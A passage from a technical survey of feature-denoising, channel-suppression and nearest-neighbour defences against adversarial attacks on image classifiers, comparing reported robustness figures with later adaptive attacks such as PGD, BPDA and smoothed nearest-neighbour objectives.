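ImageNet models have since become much more robust at the smaller budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) lists a best robust accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy, though the newest model on the leaderboard it used dated from 2024.

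## Do other ways of cleaning or suppressing features work?

The denoising blocks of Xie and colleagues filter feature maps inside an adversarially trained network. Other defences clean the image before it reaches the classifier, or scale down the features that attacks tend to activate. Cleaning the image for an ordinary classifier failed completely once an attacker took the cleaning into account. Layers added to adversarially trained networks have done better, but they rarely add more than a few points, and some of that gain disappears under a better attack or against a fairer baseline.

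### Cleaning the image before the network

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao and colleagues put a denoising network in front of an ordinary Inception-v3 classifier and did not change the classifier's weights. The denoiser takes an image $x^*$, estimates the perturbation and subtracts it to give a cleaned image $\hat{x}$.

They first trained the denoiser to minimize the pixel-by-pixel distance between its output $\hat{x}$ and the original image $x$. On attacks with a budget of 16 (on the 0-to-255 scale), it cut the average distance from the original by 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer, and by the top of the classifier it was almost as large as without the denoiser.

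Liao and colleagues therefore changed what the denoiser was trained to match. If $f_l(x)$ is the classifier's output at a late layer $l$, the new loss is

$$L=\|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the deep features of the cleaned image and those of the original. With class scores as the features, accuracy on the same attacks rose to 69.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. Oddly, the cleaned images were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images had been. The guided denoiser removes some of the perturbation, but it also adds one of its own that pushes the deep features back towards the right class.

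The method also needed only 30,000 clean training images, and a denoiser trained for Inception-v3 protected a ResNet nearly as well as one trained for that ResNet (71.7% accuracy compared with 72.9%, at a perturbation budget of 16). An entry with four classifiers, each behind its own denoiser, placed first among 107 teams in the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences.

That competition scored each defence on its accuracy across 156 attacks. If the score is close to an average, a defence can fail completely against two of them and lose little more than one percentage point. Xie and colleagues used a stricter test, which counted an image only if the defence classified it correctly under all five of the contest's best attacks. The winner's accuracy fell to 0.04%. Two attacks did most of the damage, but even without them its accuracy was only 13.4%. The perturbation budget in this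 test was twice the largest used to train the denoiser, but Xie and colleagues' own networks were also tested at twice their training budget and did far better.

### The white-box attack on the guided denoiser

All of those attacks were black-box. Liao and colleagues also reported "white-box" results, including the 69.2% above, but they had computed the perturbations without the denoiser in place. They acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word, since such an attacker doesn't know there is a defence. The term comes from Carlini and Wagner, who had defined the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak case only to show that some defences failed even against it.

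Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and ran ordinary PGD on it. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time. Liao and colleagues had measured 75.2% accuracy against oblivious attacks at the same limit.

The attack needed neither BPDA nor EOT, because the denoiser is differentiable and contains no randomness. An attacker can compute gradients through the denoiser and classifier together, as if they were a single, somewhat deeper network. The denoiser's training examples came from FGSM and its multi-step version, run on three fixed classifiers with no denoiser in front, so it was never trained against attacks on the combined system.

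Athalye and Carlini also broke Pixel Deflection, a defence that replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. Replacing pixels isn't differentiable, so they used BPDA for that step. Accuracy again fell to 0%.

### Denoisers in the hidden layers

Small denoisers can also be placed between layers. *Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) tested denoising autoencoders, which are networks that learn to restore a clean signal from a corrupted copy. Features of real images occupy only a small region of the space of possible feature values. An attack is thought to push features out of this region, and the autoencoder is meant to bring them back. Lamb and colleagues argued that this should be easier in deep layers, where the region has a simpler shape than it does in the space of raw pixels.

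For the features $h$ of a hidden layer, a fortified layer computes

$$\tilde{h}=D(E(h+n)),$$

where $n$ is random noise, $E$ compresses the features and $D$ reconstructs them. Training uses two reconstruction losses. One asks the autoencoder to recover a clean image's features after the addition of noise, and the other asks it to recover them from the features of an adversarial version of that image. The whole network trains on both, together with the usual classification loss on clean and adversarial images.

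The gains over adversarial training alone were small:

| Data and white-box attack | Adversarial training | With fortified layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 96.98% | 98.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), PGD, ε = 0.1 | 77.90% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 79.34% | 81.80% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 79.57% | 80.47% |

The CIFAR-10 results are hard to trust. Making the attack budget ten times as large should have lowered the baseline's accuracy much further, but accuracy didn't fall at all. Lamb and colleagues trained and tested with the same attack at the same settings, so the networks may have overfitted to FGSM, a problem that Mądry and colleagues had found at large budgets. Lamb and colleagues tested only FGSM on CIFAR-10, so their results on that dataset are weak evidence of robust accuracy.

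Other results in the paper suggest that denoising was not always what helped. In a black-box test on MNIST, fortified layers raised accuracy from 93.83% to 97.82%, but a network with the extra layers but neither reconstruction loss reached 96.98%. In the white-box FGSM test on MNIST, at ε = 0.3, fortified layers raised accuracy from 96.36% to 97.97%. Adversarial training alone reached 99.2% when Lamb and colleagues replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which lets through a small fraction of each negative value. They concluded that their own baselines and those in earlier papers had been too weak.

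*Fortified Networks* tests for gradient masking. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD with a very large perturbation budget reduced accuracy to zero, as expected when the gradient is usable. This makes complete masking unlikely, but the results could still modestly overestimate robustness at small budgets. The paper also states that fortified layers improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

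### Suppressing channels

Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) scales down whole feature maps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) measured how often images of one class activated each of the 512 channels in a late layer of a ResNet-18. Clean images activated some channels often and others rarely. Adversarial images activated the channels more evenly, including ones that clean images of that class rarely activated. Adversarial training reduced this difference but did not remove it.

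A CAS module averages each channel over all positions and feeds the averages to a small linear classifier, which guesses the class. The module then multiplies each channel by that classifier's weight for the guessed class. If $\bar f_k$ is the average of channel $k$ and $M_{kc}$ its weight for class $c$, then

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_c\sum_k M_{kc}\,\bar f_k,\qquad \tilde f_k=M_{k\hat{y}}\,f_k.$$

During training, the correct label takes the place of the guess.

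Suppose a layer has one channel for wings and one for wheels. Their weights are 1 and 0.1 for "bird", and 0.1 and 1 for "car". A bird under a mild attack gives averages of 0.9 for wings and 0.4 for wheels. The scores are 0.94 for bird and 0.49 for car, so the module picks bird and cuts the false wheel signal from 0.4 to 0.04. If the attacker raises the wheel channel to 1.0, the scores become 1.00 for bird and 1.09 for car. The module then picks car, keeps the wheel signal at 1.0 and cuts the true wing signal from 0.9 to 0.09, so its wrong choice strengthens the attack.

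On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Bai and colleagues reported that CAS raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 46.50% to 48.88% under 20-step PGD, and from 84.27% to 86.79% on clean images. The increase was much larger against NAttack, a query attack, where accuracy rose from 45.05% to 83.32%. They attributed this to channel suppression widening the margin between class scores, which NAttack works on.

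White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of CAS to 48.88% by finding adversarial examples within the budget. Accuracy was 83.32% under NAttack because, with at most 20,000 queries per image, it failed to find some of the adversarial examples that exist, so the higher score isn't evidence of robustness.

### What happened when attackers aimed at the module

Bai and colleagues did attack the module as well as the final output, but they gave the two the same relative weight as in training. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, let the attacker choose. Their attack maximizes

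$$\frac{1}{1+\beta}L_{\text{final}}+\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}L_{\text{module}},$$

where a large $\beta$ puts the effort into making the modules guess wrong. (With several modules, $L_{\text{module}}$ is their average loss.)

When 100-step PGD attacked only the final output ($\beta=0$), the CAS network's accuracy was 88.24%, slightly higher than its clean accuracy of 86.73%. Accuracy was 56.02% at $\beta=1$ and 47.70% at $\beta=10$. When the attack targeted one module instead of the final output, accuracy fell to 43.22%, below the 44.72% of the same adversarially trained network without CAS.

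The likely reason is that the module's choice of class is discrete. The gradient of the final loss therefore carries no information about how to change that choice, so PGD on that loss has no useful direction to follow. The module's own loss is smooth, and PGD can follow its gradient directly to a wrong choice. This is gradient masking, and it would also explain the NAttack result if small changes to an image seldom change the chosen class and so barely affect the scores that the attacker sees.

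Bai and colleagues had also attacked the module alone, but measured 47.99% under 20-step PGD, compared with Yan and colleagues' 45.29%. Yan and colleagues' network had two CAS modules, whereas Bai and colleagues got their best results with one, which may account for part of the difference. *FACM* (2022), which proposes a rival method based on intermediate layers, also found CAS weaker than its own method under a range of white-box and query attacks, except NAttack.

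### Does a better choice of channels help?

Yan and colleagues proposed channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS) as a replacement for CAS. As in CAS, a small "probe" network makes a preliminary prediction, but CIFS uses the two most likely classes. It computes how much the sum of their scores would change if each channel's activation increased slightly, then turns these gradients into multipliers that favour the most relevant channels. In the bird example, wings and wheels would be equally relevant to the pair "bird or car", so CIFS would scale both equally and the later layers would determine the class.

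CIFS uses two classes because an attack often leaves the correct class in second place. Under 20-step PGD, the plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the correct class first for 46.62% of images, and first or second for 71.71%. CIFS adds only about 4% to the time for each pass through the training data.

Yan and colleagues compared the three networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. For the last-epoch PGD results, the attacker used whichever value of $\beta$ did the most damage. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

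| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, last epoch | 100-step PGD, last epoch | 100-step PGD, best epoch | Two AutoAttack attacks, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.56% | 44.72% | 49.47% | 44.00% |
| With CAS | 86.73% | 43.22% | 45.69% | 42.70% |
| With CIFS | 83.86% | 48.70% | 49.76% | 46.20% |

At the end of training, CIFS is 4.0 points ahead of the plain network under PGD. Its lead falls to 2.2 points in the last column, for which Yan and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks (one white-box and one query-based) on 2,000 images.

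The best-epoch column matters more. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so a network's robust accuracy peaks partway through training and then declines. The plain ResNet-18 lost nearly five points after its peak, while the one with CIFS lost about one. At their peaks, they differ by 0.3 points. Stopping the plain network's training early would have given more robustness than adding CIFS and training to the end. On WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, the plain version peaked higher, at 54.17% against 52.03% with CIFS.

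Yan and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to compare results at the end of training because overfitting is a problem, and they present reducing it as a benefit of CIFS. This helps someone who can't choose when to stop training, but the CIFAR-10 results give little evidence that CIFS raises the network's best achievable robustness. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CIFS did keep a lead of 0.8 points at the best epoch.

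CIFS also worked poorly with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions for clean and perturbed images. Under 100-step PGD, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had 48.83% accuracy without CIFS and 43.65% with it.

### Correcting features instead of discarding them

Later designs have moved from suppressing features to correcting them. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) scales each activation separately, on the grounds that one multiplier for a whole channel is too coarse. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), Kim and colleagues argued in 2023 that discarding features an attack can easily change may also discard useful information. Their feature separation and recalibration (FSR) module splits a layer's features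 into robust and non-robust parts, then adjusts the non-robust part to recover what is useful in it. A successor, FTA2C, refines the adjustment by bringing the features of clean and adversarial images closer together.

*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) applies the same idea to spatial detail. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture, where earlier studies had found most of the adversarial perturbation. Filtering out the high frequencies would remove useful detail as well. The method therefore keeps the low-frequency features $f_{LF}$ as they are, passes the high-frequency ones through a small three-layer network that produces corrected features $\hat f_{HF}$, and adds the two:

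$$\hat f=\hat f_{HF}+f_{LF}.$$

The objection to discarding features is sound: in the worked example of CAS, a wrong guess removed nine tenths of the true signal. But recalibration still has the weakness that Yan and colleagues exploited, because a learned module decides how to treat each feature and a white-box attacker can target that decision. An evaluation of such a design should therefore supplement ordinary PGD or AutoAttack scores with an attack on the module itself, at several weightings, as in the tests of CAS and CIFS.

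### Blocking small variations

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a fixed operation to a network that has already finished adversarial training. It measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel over the training set. Then, before every activation function, it blocks variations that lie close to the mean:

$$S(h)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |h-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

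A single setting, $\alpha$, controls the width of the blocked range throughout the network. The reasoning is that values near a channel's mean are common and carry little information about a particular image, yet they let an attacker make many small changes.

If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a blocked range from 0.1 to 0.3, a perturbation that moves a value from 0.16 to 0.27 has no effect, because both values become 0.2. A perturbation that moves a value from 0.28 to 0.32 changes the output from 0.2 to 0.32, so a change of 0.04 becomes 0.12. The operation removes changes inside the range but can magnify those that cross its edge. Whether this helps the network depends on how many values are near the edges and how much the later layers rely on them.

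*MeanSparse* claims better robustness with no loss of clean accuracy, and avoiding further adversarial training would save a lot of computation. However, its blocked range makes the defence harder to test, because the derivative there is zero and PGD gets no gradient from those values. A gain that holds up under BPDA would be much stronger evidence than one measured with the exact gradient.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

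The training method changes accuracy under attack by tens of points, while an added layer changes it by a few in either direction. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the guided denoiser had 0% accuracy under attack at 4/255. At the same budget, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 from Qin and colleagues, without a denoiser, kept 39.7% against an untargeted attack. In adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the effect of CAS and CIFS on accuracy under 100-step PGD ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of about 4, depending on the module, the form of adversarial training and when training stopped.

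These experiments don't separate the two influences cleanly, because they also differ in data, architecture and the position of the added layers. The guided denoiser was never trained against attacks computed through it, though Liao and colleagues mentioned generating attacks during training as future work. A denoiser and classifier trained together in that way would be an adversarially trained network with extra layers at the front. Lamb and colleagues tried something close to this on CIFAR-10, with an autoencoder on the pixels and a reconstruction loss on the hidden features. Their network scored 79.77% under FGSM, against 79.34% for adversarial training alone.

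## Can comparing an image with other images cancel a perturbation?

The non-local filter of Xie and colleagues averages over positions in a single image, so it can't remove a perturbation that all the similar positions share. A layer could instead use features from other images as a clean reference, because an attacker who alters one photograph of a bird doesn't alter the defender's own photographs of birds. PeerNets replace an image's features with averages of features from other images. They did far better than ordinary networks in their designers' tests, but those tests did not include an attack on the step that chooses which features to average. Two related defences compare an image's deep features with those of training images, and attacks reduced their accuracy to 17% and about 1%.

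### How a peer layer works

Svoboda, Masci and colleagues (2018), in *PeerNets*, inserted "peer regularization" layers into standard convolutional networks. The comparison images are called peers, and they pass through the same network, so they have feature maps of their own at every layer. For each position $p$ in the test image's feature map, the layer takes the feature vector $x_p$ and finds the K = 10 most similar vectors among all positions of all peers, usually by cosine distance (the angle between two vectors). It then replaces $x_p$ with their weighted mean:

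$$\tilde{x}_p=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,x_{q_k},\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{e^{a(x_p,\,x_{q_k})}}{\sum_{k'=1}^{K}e^{a(x_p,\,x_{q_{k'}})}}.$$

Here $x_{q_k}$ is the $k$-th neighbour and $a$ is a small learned layer that scores how relevant the neighbour is. (The published formula also applies a leaky ReLU to each exponential, which changes nothing because exponentials are always positive.)

At test time, every neighbour comes from another image, and the test image's own vector only determines which neighbours the layer uses and how it weights them. The denoising block of Xie and colleagues, by contrast, has a skip connection that carries the unfiltered features forward.

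Ideally the layer would search the whole training set, but that takes too much memory and computation. During training, the peers are the images in the current batch, which has 64 images for CIFAR-10. To make up for the small number of peers, Svoboda and colleagues added randomness by dropping 20% of the distances during the neighbour search and half of the attention weights. At test time they drew 50 random training images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 500 for CIFAR-100. They typically repeated the forward pass ten times, with new draws each time, and averaged the results. With an 8×8 feature map, 50 peers supply 3,200 candidate vectors for each position.

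The search is slow. With 100 peers, a ResNet-32 with two peer layers took 1.5 seconds to classify a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.4 seconds for the ordinary network. Training took about twice as long per batch. Svoboda and colleagues described their code as unoptimized.

### When the neighbours stay the same, and when they change

Suppose a feature map has two channels, one for wheels and one for sky, and the layer averages three neighbours with equal weights. The peers contain three sky positions, with features (0, 1), (0.1, 1) and (0.2, 1), and three wheel positions, with features (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2). A sky position in the test image has features (0.1, 1). Its neighbours are the three sky positions, whose mean is also (0.1, 1), so the layer does not change its features.

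An attacker now raises its wheel channel to 0.5. The vector (0.5, 1) still points closer to the sky positions than to the wheel positions, so the neighbours are the same as before and the output is again (0.1, 1), which removes the perturbation completely. In the earlier example of a filter within one image, a false activation of 0.5 fell only to 0.30.

A larger change has a very different effect:

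| Wheel channel after the attack | Neighbours | Output (wheel, sky) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | three sky | (0.10, 1.00) |
| 0.8 | three sky | (0.10, 1.00) |
| 0.9 | two sky, one wheel | (0.43, 0.73) |
| 1.1 | one sky, two wheel | (0.73, 0.43) |
| 1.3 | three wheel | (1.00, 0.10) |

At 1.3, the layer discards the sky signal, which the attacker hadn't changed, and substitutes the features of a real wheel. When the attacker raises one channel by 0.5, from 0.8 to 1.3, both output channels change by 0.9. The layer therefore suppresses small changes and magnifies those that pass the switching point.

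The layers before the peer layer determine whether a small change to the pixels can get that far. In the CIFAR-10 network, both peer layers come late, one where the feature maps last change size and the other just before the classifier. All the earlier layers are ordinary ones without adversarial training, and perturbations tend to grow as they pass through such layers.

The example also shows why the defence is hard to test. While the neighbours stay the same, the derivative of the layer's output is

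$$\frac{\partial\tilde{x}_p}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,(x_{q_k}-\tilde{x}_p)\,\nabla a_k^\top,$$

where $\nabla a_k$ is the gradient of the $k$-th score. Each term contains the difference between a neighbour and the mean of the neighbours. If all ten neighbours are nearly alike, the differences are close to zero and so is the gradient. Even when it isn't, the gradient only describes how to shift weight among the present neighbours. It contains nothing about the wheel positions that would replace them after a larger change. PGD can follow this gradient exactly and still miss an adversarial example within its budget.

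### The designers' results on CIFAR-10

Svoboda and colleagues focused mainly on universal perturbations, in which an attacker adds the same pattern to every image. They computed a separate pattern for each network and limited its Euclidean length to a fraction ρ of the average image's length. The 2019 conference version of *PeerNets* added comparisons with two other defences, MagNet and BRELU. MagNet is a separately trained module that cleans images. BRELU puts an upper limit on the ReLU, and its network trains on images with random noise. The table gives accuracy on the perturbed images.

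| Network | Clean accuracy | ρ = 0.04 | ρ = 0.08 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 92.7% | 55.3% | 26.8% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-32 with MagNet | 92.7% | 57.1% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-32 with BRELU and noise | 87.4% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-32 with peer layers | 89.3% | 87.3% | 83.3% | 70.0% |
| Wider ResNet-32 | 94.2% | 44.5% | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| Wider ResNet-32 with peer layers | 90.7% | 85.3% | 75.5% | 60.8% |

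Under the strongest perturbation, peer layers raise accuracy from 23% to 70%, but they lower accuracy on clean images by about three points. The random draws contribute little to these results. With one pass instead of ten, accuracy was 69.3% under the same perturbation and 88.2% on clean images.

BRELU with noise gets most of the same gain without comparing images, and at ρ = 0.04 it does as well as the peer layers. A universal perturbation is also a weak attack, because one pattern has to work on every image. An attacker can usually compute a new perturbation for each image.

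On CIFAR-100, peer layers lower clean accuracy by 5.2 points at the original width. Svoboda and colleagues suggested that doubling the number of feature maps in the last stages recovers clean accuracy without raising the fooling rate as much as it does in an ordinary ResNet. The results at ρ = 0.04 support this, with the fooling rate rising by 3.9 points with peer layers and 10.9 without. At ρ = 0.10, however, the rises are nearly the same, at 9.8 points with peer layers and 10.2 without.

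Attacks tailored to each image gave a more mixed picture. The 2018 preprint reports these fooling rates for untargeted FGSM, with ε on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Largest ε allowed | ResNet-32 | With peer layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.1% | 17.7% |
| 0.1 | 89.7% | 61.6% |
| 1.0 | 98.9% | 91.2% |

For each image, the attack tried ten step sizes up to the limit and stopped at the first success. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 0.031, lies between the first two rows. At 0.1, about three times that budget, a single gradient step fools the peer network on most images. Svoboda and colleagues say they tested 100 images, but 100 images can't give a rate of 17.7%, so it is unclear how many they actually used.

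Other tests in the preprint did use 100 images. In one of them, gradient descent with a limit of 0.1 fooled the ordinary network on 59 images and the peer network on 22. That ratio of almost three is similar to the one in the headline claim, that PeerNets are up to three times more robust. But the attack was weak. It failed on 41 images against the ordinary network at a limit of 0.1, while PGD in the conference version fooled the same architecture on every test image at a limit of 0.013.

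### What PGD and the query attacks added

The conference version adds tests of PGD and query attacks, and a comparison with adversarial training. PGD fooled both networks on every image, but it required an average perturbation of 16.25 on the 0-to-255 scale for the peer network, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary ResNet-32. The most resistant image required ε = 0.651 on the 0-to-1 scale.

This would be a 26-fold gain from two extra layers, with no adversarial training, but the figure of 0.651 is one reason to doubt it. A perturbation budget of 0.5 can turn any image grey, so only images from the class that the network assigns to grey should still be classified correctly at that budget. The most resistant image may be one of them, but it is at least as likely that PGD had trouble finding adversarial examples that existed.

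In the second test, Svoboda and colleagues ran the attack supplied with Mądry and colleagues' public code. The peer network kept 64.8% accuracy, while two adversarially trained ResNet-32s kept 45.5% and 42.5%. Its clean accuracy here is 77.4%, not the 89.3% reported elsewhere, and Svoboda and colleagues don't explain the difference. Beating adversarial training by nearly 20 points without training on adversarial examples would be remarkable, but the result holds only if the gradients were useful to the attack.

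Svoboda and colleagues argued that their network's robustness didn't come from gradient masking. They pointed out that an unlimited attack on it always succeeds, that iterative attacks do better than single-step ones, and that white-box attacks do better than black-box ones. Athalye and colleagues had proposed these checks for detecting gradient masking. Failing one is strong evidence of masking, but passing them all doesn't rule it out.

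The query attack, which estimates the gradient from changes in the scores, is the weakest part of the argument. On the ordinary ResNet-32, it and the white-box attack both fooled 100% of images at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. On the peer network, the iterative white-box attack fooled 45% of images and the query attack 28%. Both attacks follow the local gradient, so both miss a change of neighbours that lies further away. If the network draws new peers for each query, the draw also adds noise to the score differences. A transfer attack or a decision-based attack would have been a more independent check. With 100 images, the margin of error on the 45% is about ten points either way.

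### Attacking nearest neighbours directly

Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, presents an attacker with the same obstacle. At every layer of the network, it finds the training images whose features are closest to the test image's. It then predicts the most common class among these neighbours. It also computes a credibility score by counting the neighbours whose labels differ from the prediction and comparing that count with those for a set of held-out images. Adversarial examples should get low scores, which would let the defender reject them.

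Papernot and McDaniel attacked their own defence, with little success, by pushing the image's first-layer features towards those of one image from another class. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) thought this goal was too strict, since an attacker only needs enough of the neighbours to belong to the wrong class.

The difficulty is that a training image either counts as a neighbour or doesn't. If $\eta$ is the distance to the k-th neighbour, an image inside $\eta$ has one vote and an image outside has none, so the derivative of the vote is zero almost everywhere. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this cut-off with a smooth curve. For $m$ training images $x_i$ and features $f_\lambda$ at layer $\lambda$, their attack solves

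$$\min_{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\lambda\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4t}},$$

with $w_i=1$ for images of the class the attacker wants and $w_i=-1$ for images of the original class. A wanted image that lies 0.5 beyond the cut-off contributes 0.88 to the sum, and its contribution falls steadily as the perturbed image approaches it. The attack therefore has a direction to follow before any neighbour has changed. To save time, they fixed $\eta_\lambda$ at an average value instead of searching for neighbours at each step.

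The test used MNIST with 75 neighbours per layer. Accuracy on clean images was 98.8%. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, accuracy fell to 88.9% under the earlier attack and 17.4% under the new one. At a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell to zero. Some perturbed digits were ambiguous to a human reader, such as a 4 with its top closed, but this happened mostly with attacks that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length.

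Rejecting every image with a credibility score below 0.1 caught many of the adversarial examples, but it substantially lowered accuracy on clean digits, to 91.2%, and 28% of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.2 still passed. Sitawarin and Wagner hadn't tried to raise the adversarial examples' scores, and suggested that some simple tuning would do so. They still considered DkNN a promising direction.

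Their results also bear on where in the network to compare images. A plain nearest-neighbour classifier on the raw pixels kept 85.1% accuracy at ε = 0.2, far more than the deep version. Without a per-pixel limit, successful perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 6.6 against the raw-pixel classifier and 2.2 against the deep one. The two attacks may not be equally effective, but the gap is consistent with the network magnifying perturbations before the comparison. In their illustrated example, most neighbours at the first layer still belonged to the correct class, while almost all those at the last layer belonged to the wrong one. PeerNets also compare images late in the network.

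*AdvKnn* (2019) took a similar approach to the missing gradient, with a differentiable block that approximates the distribution of the nearest neighbours.

### A graph-Laplacian output layer

Comparison with other images can also replace the final layer of a network. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense via the Data-Dependent Activation, Total Variation Minimization, and Adversarial Training*, removed the usual softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, and interpolated labels from a "template" of 500 labelled training images. Leaving aside some extra weight for the labelled images, the score $u(x)$ of a test image for a given class satisfies

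$$u(x)=\frac{\sum_y w(x,y)\,u(y)}{\sum_y w(x,y)},\qquad w(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $x$ and $y$ stand for the images' deep features and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For template images $u(y)$ is fixed at 1 or 0, according to the label. The sum also includes the other test images in the batch, whose scores are unknown, so the layer solves a system of linear equations for all of them together. The name comes from the graph Laplacian, the matrix that describes such a system.

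If the features lie near two cats, weighted 0.8 and 0.5, and one dog, weighted 0.3, the score for "cat" is 1.3/1.6, or 0.81. An attacker who moves the features towards the dog until the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 lowers the score to 0.36. The formula does not stop the features from moving, but training the network with this layer might help by teaching it to keep its classes further apart.

Wang and colleagues found the layer's gradient hard to compute, so for both training and attacks they used the gradient of an ordinary linear layer trained alongside it. This is effectively BPDA, though they did not use that name. On CIFAR-10, the layer raised a ResNet-56's accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.02 (on the 0-to-1 scale) from 36.9% to 58.5%, but ten steps of iterative FGSM, which is PGD without a random start, reduced accuracy to about 1% or less at every budget tested.

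Adding smoothed images to the training set and smoothing each adversarial image before classifying it brought accuracy under the iterative attack back up to 38–40%. But the attack was computed without the smoothing, and an ordinary ResNet-56 given the same treatment reached about 38%. The graph-Laplacian layer added 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points.

The layer looks much better when combined with adversarial training. A ResNet-20 with both kept about 69% accuracy under the iterative attack, compared with about 46% for an adversarially trained network with softmax, and the lead was close to 23 points at every budget from 1/255 to 8/255. However, the attack again used the borrowed gradient, and another experiment in the paper gives reason to distrust that gradient. When Wang and colleagues attacked the ResNet-56 without adversarial training, perturbations computed on an ordinary softmax network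 did slightly more damage than white-box FGSM at every budget from 0.04 upwards. At 0.06, the transferred perturbations left 39.3% accuracy and the white-box ones 42.3%, so the borrowed gradient evidently wasn't the best available to a white-box attacker. Wang and colleagues did not report a transfer attack on the adversarially trained network, where it would have mattered most.

The layer is also expensive. Testing a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 took 14.1 seconds with it and 0.7 seconds without.

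### What a full test of PeerNets would need

Svoboda and colleagues do not say how their attacks handled the neighbour search or whether they averaged gradients over different draws of peers. A full white-box test would have to do both. EOT applies directly because the network draws its peers at random.

The attacker can use BPDA for the neighbour search. One stand-in could spread the attention weights over all the peers' positions instead of the nearest ten, so that wheel positions influence the gradient even while the neighbours are still sky. A cruder stand-in is the identity function, which suits this layer fairly well because the output should resemble the input on clean images.

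The attack should also target the choice of neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner's objective needs few changes for this. The attacker picks positions from peers of another class and pulls the test image's features towards them until those positions replace the original neighbours. In the example above, that means pushing the wheel channel past 0.8, even though the network's output hardly changes before that point. Yan and colleagues broke CAS similarly, by attacking the module's choice of class instead of the final output. Transfer attacks from an ordinary ResNet-32 would be easy to add. Whatever the method, the attacker must measure success on the unmodified network with fresh draws of peers.

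A brief literature search found no such test of PeerNets, though one may exist. *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues, 2021), a review of related techniques, repeats the original findings and mentions the extra training time and the arbitrary choice of which training images to keep. Until someone runs the test, the 64.8% and the 26-fold gain are best read as upper limits, and the true values may be much lower.

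Experience with graph neural networks suggests that the work would be manageable. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) built adaptive attacks on seven defences for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where the attacker adds or removes links. All seven were less robust than their designers had reported, and most were little or no better than an undefended network. The attacks relaxed the non-differentiable parts of the defences, switched off hard filters while computing the perturbation, and restored the whole defence for the final measurement. One defence ignored links between nodes with dissimilar features, and a first working attack on it took about half an hour to develop.

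## Do saturating activations remove the weakness or only hide the gradient?

No one has yet tested PeerNets against an attack that works around an uninformative gradient. Such an attack removed almost all the apparent robustness of saturating networks within weeks of their publication in 2017. Training pushes each unit in a saturating network towards the flat parts of its activation function, where the gradient is close to zero. Two related designs cap the activation or round it to a few levels. Capping made almost no difference to a strong attack, and the rounded networks show signs of the same hidden gradient.

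### Units that act like switches

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from dendrites, the branches through which a biological neuron receives its signals. A dendrite's response to its inputs can be highly nonlinear, closer to a switch than to a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. If so, switch-like units might protect them.

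The sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, can serve as such a unit. It rises steeply around $z=0$ and is almost flat far from it, near 0 on one side and near 1 on the other. ReLU is flat for all negative inputs. To push units into these flat regions, Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the training loss, adapted from earlier work on autoencoders:

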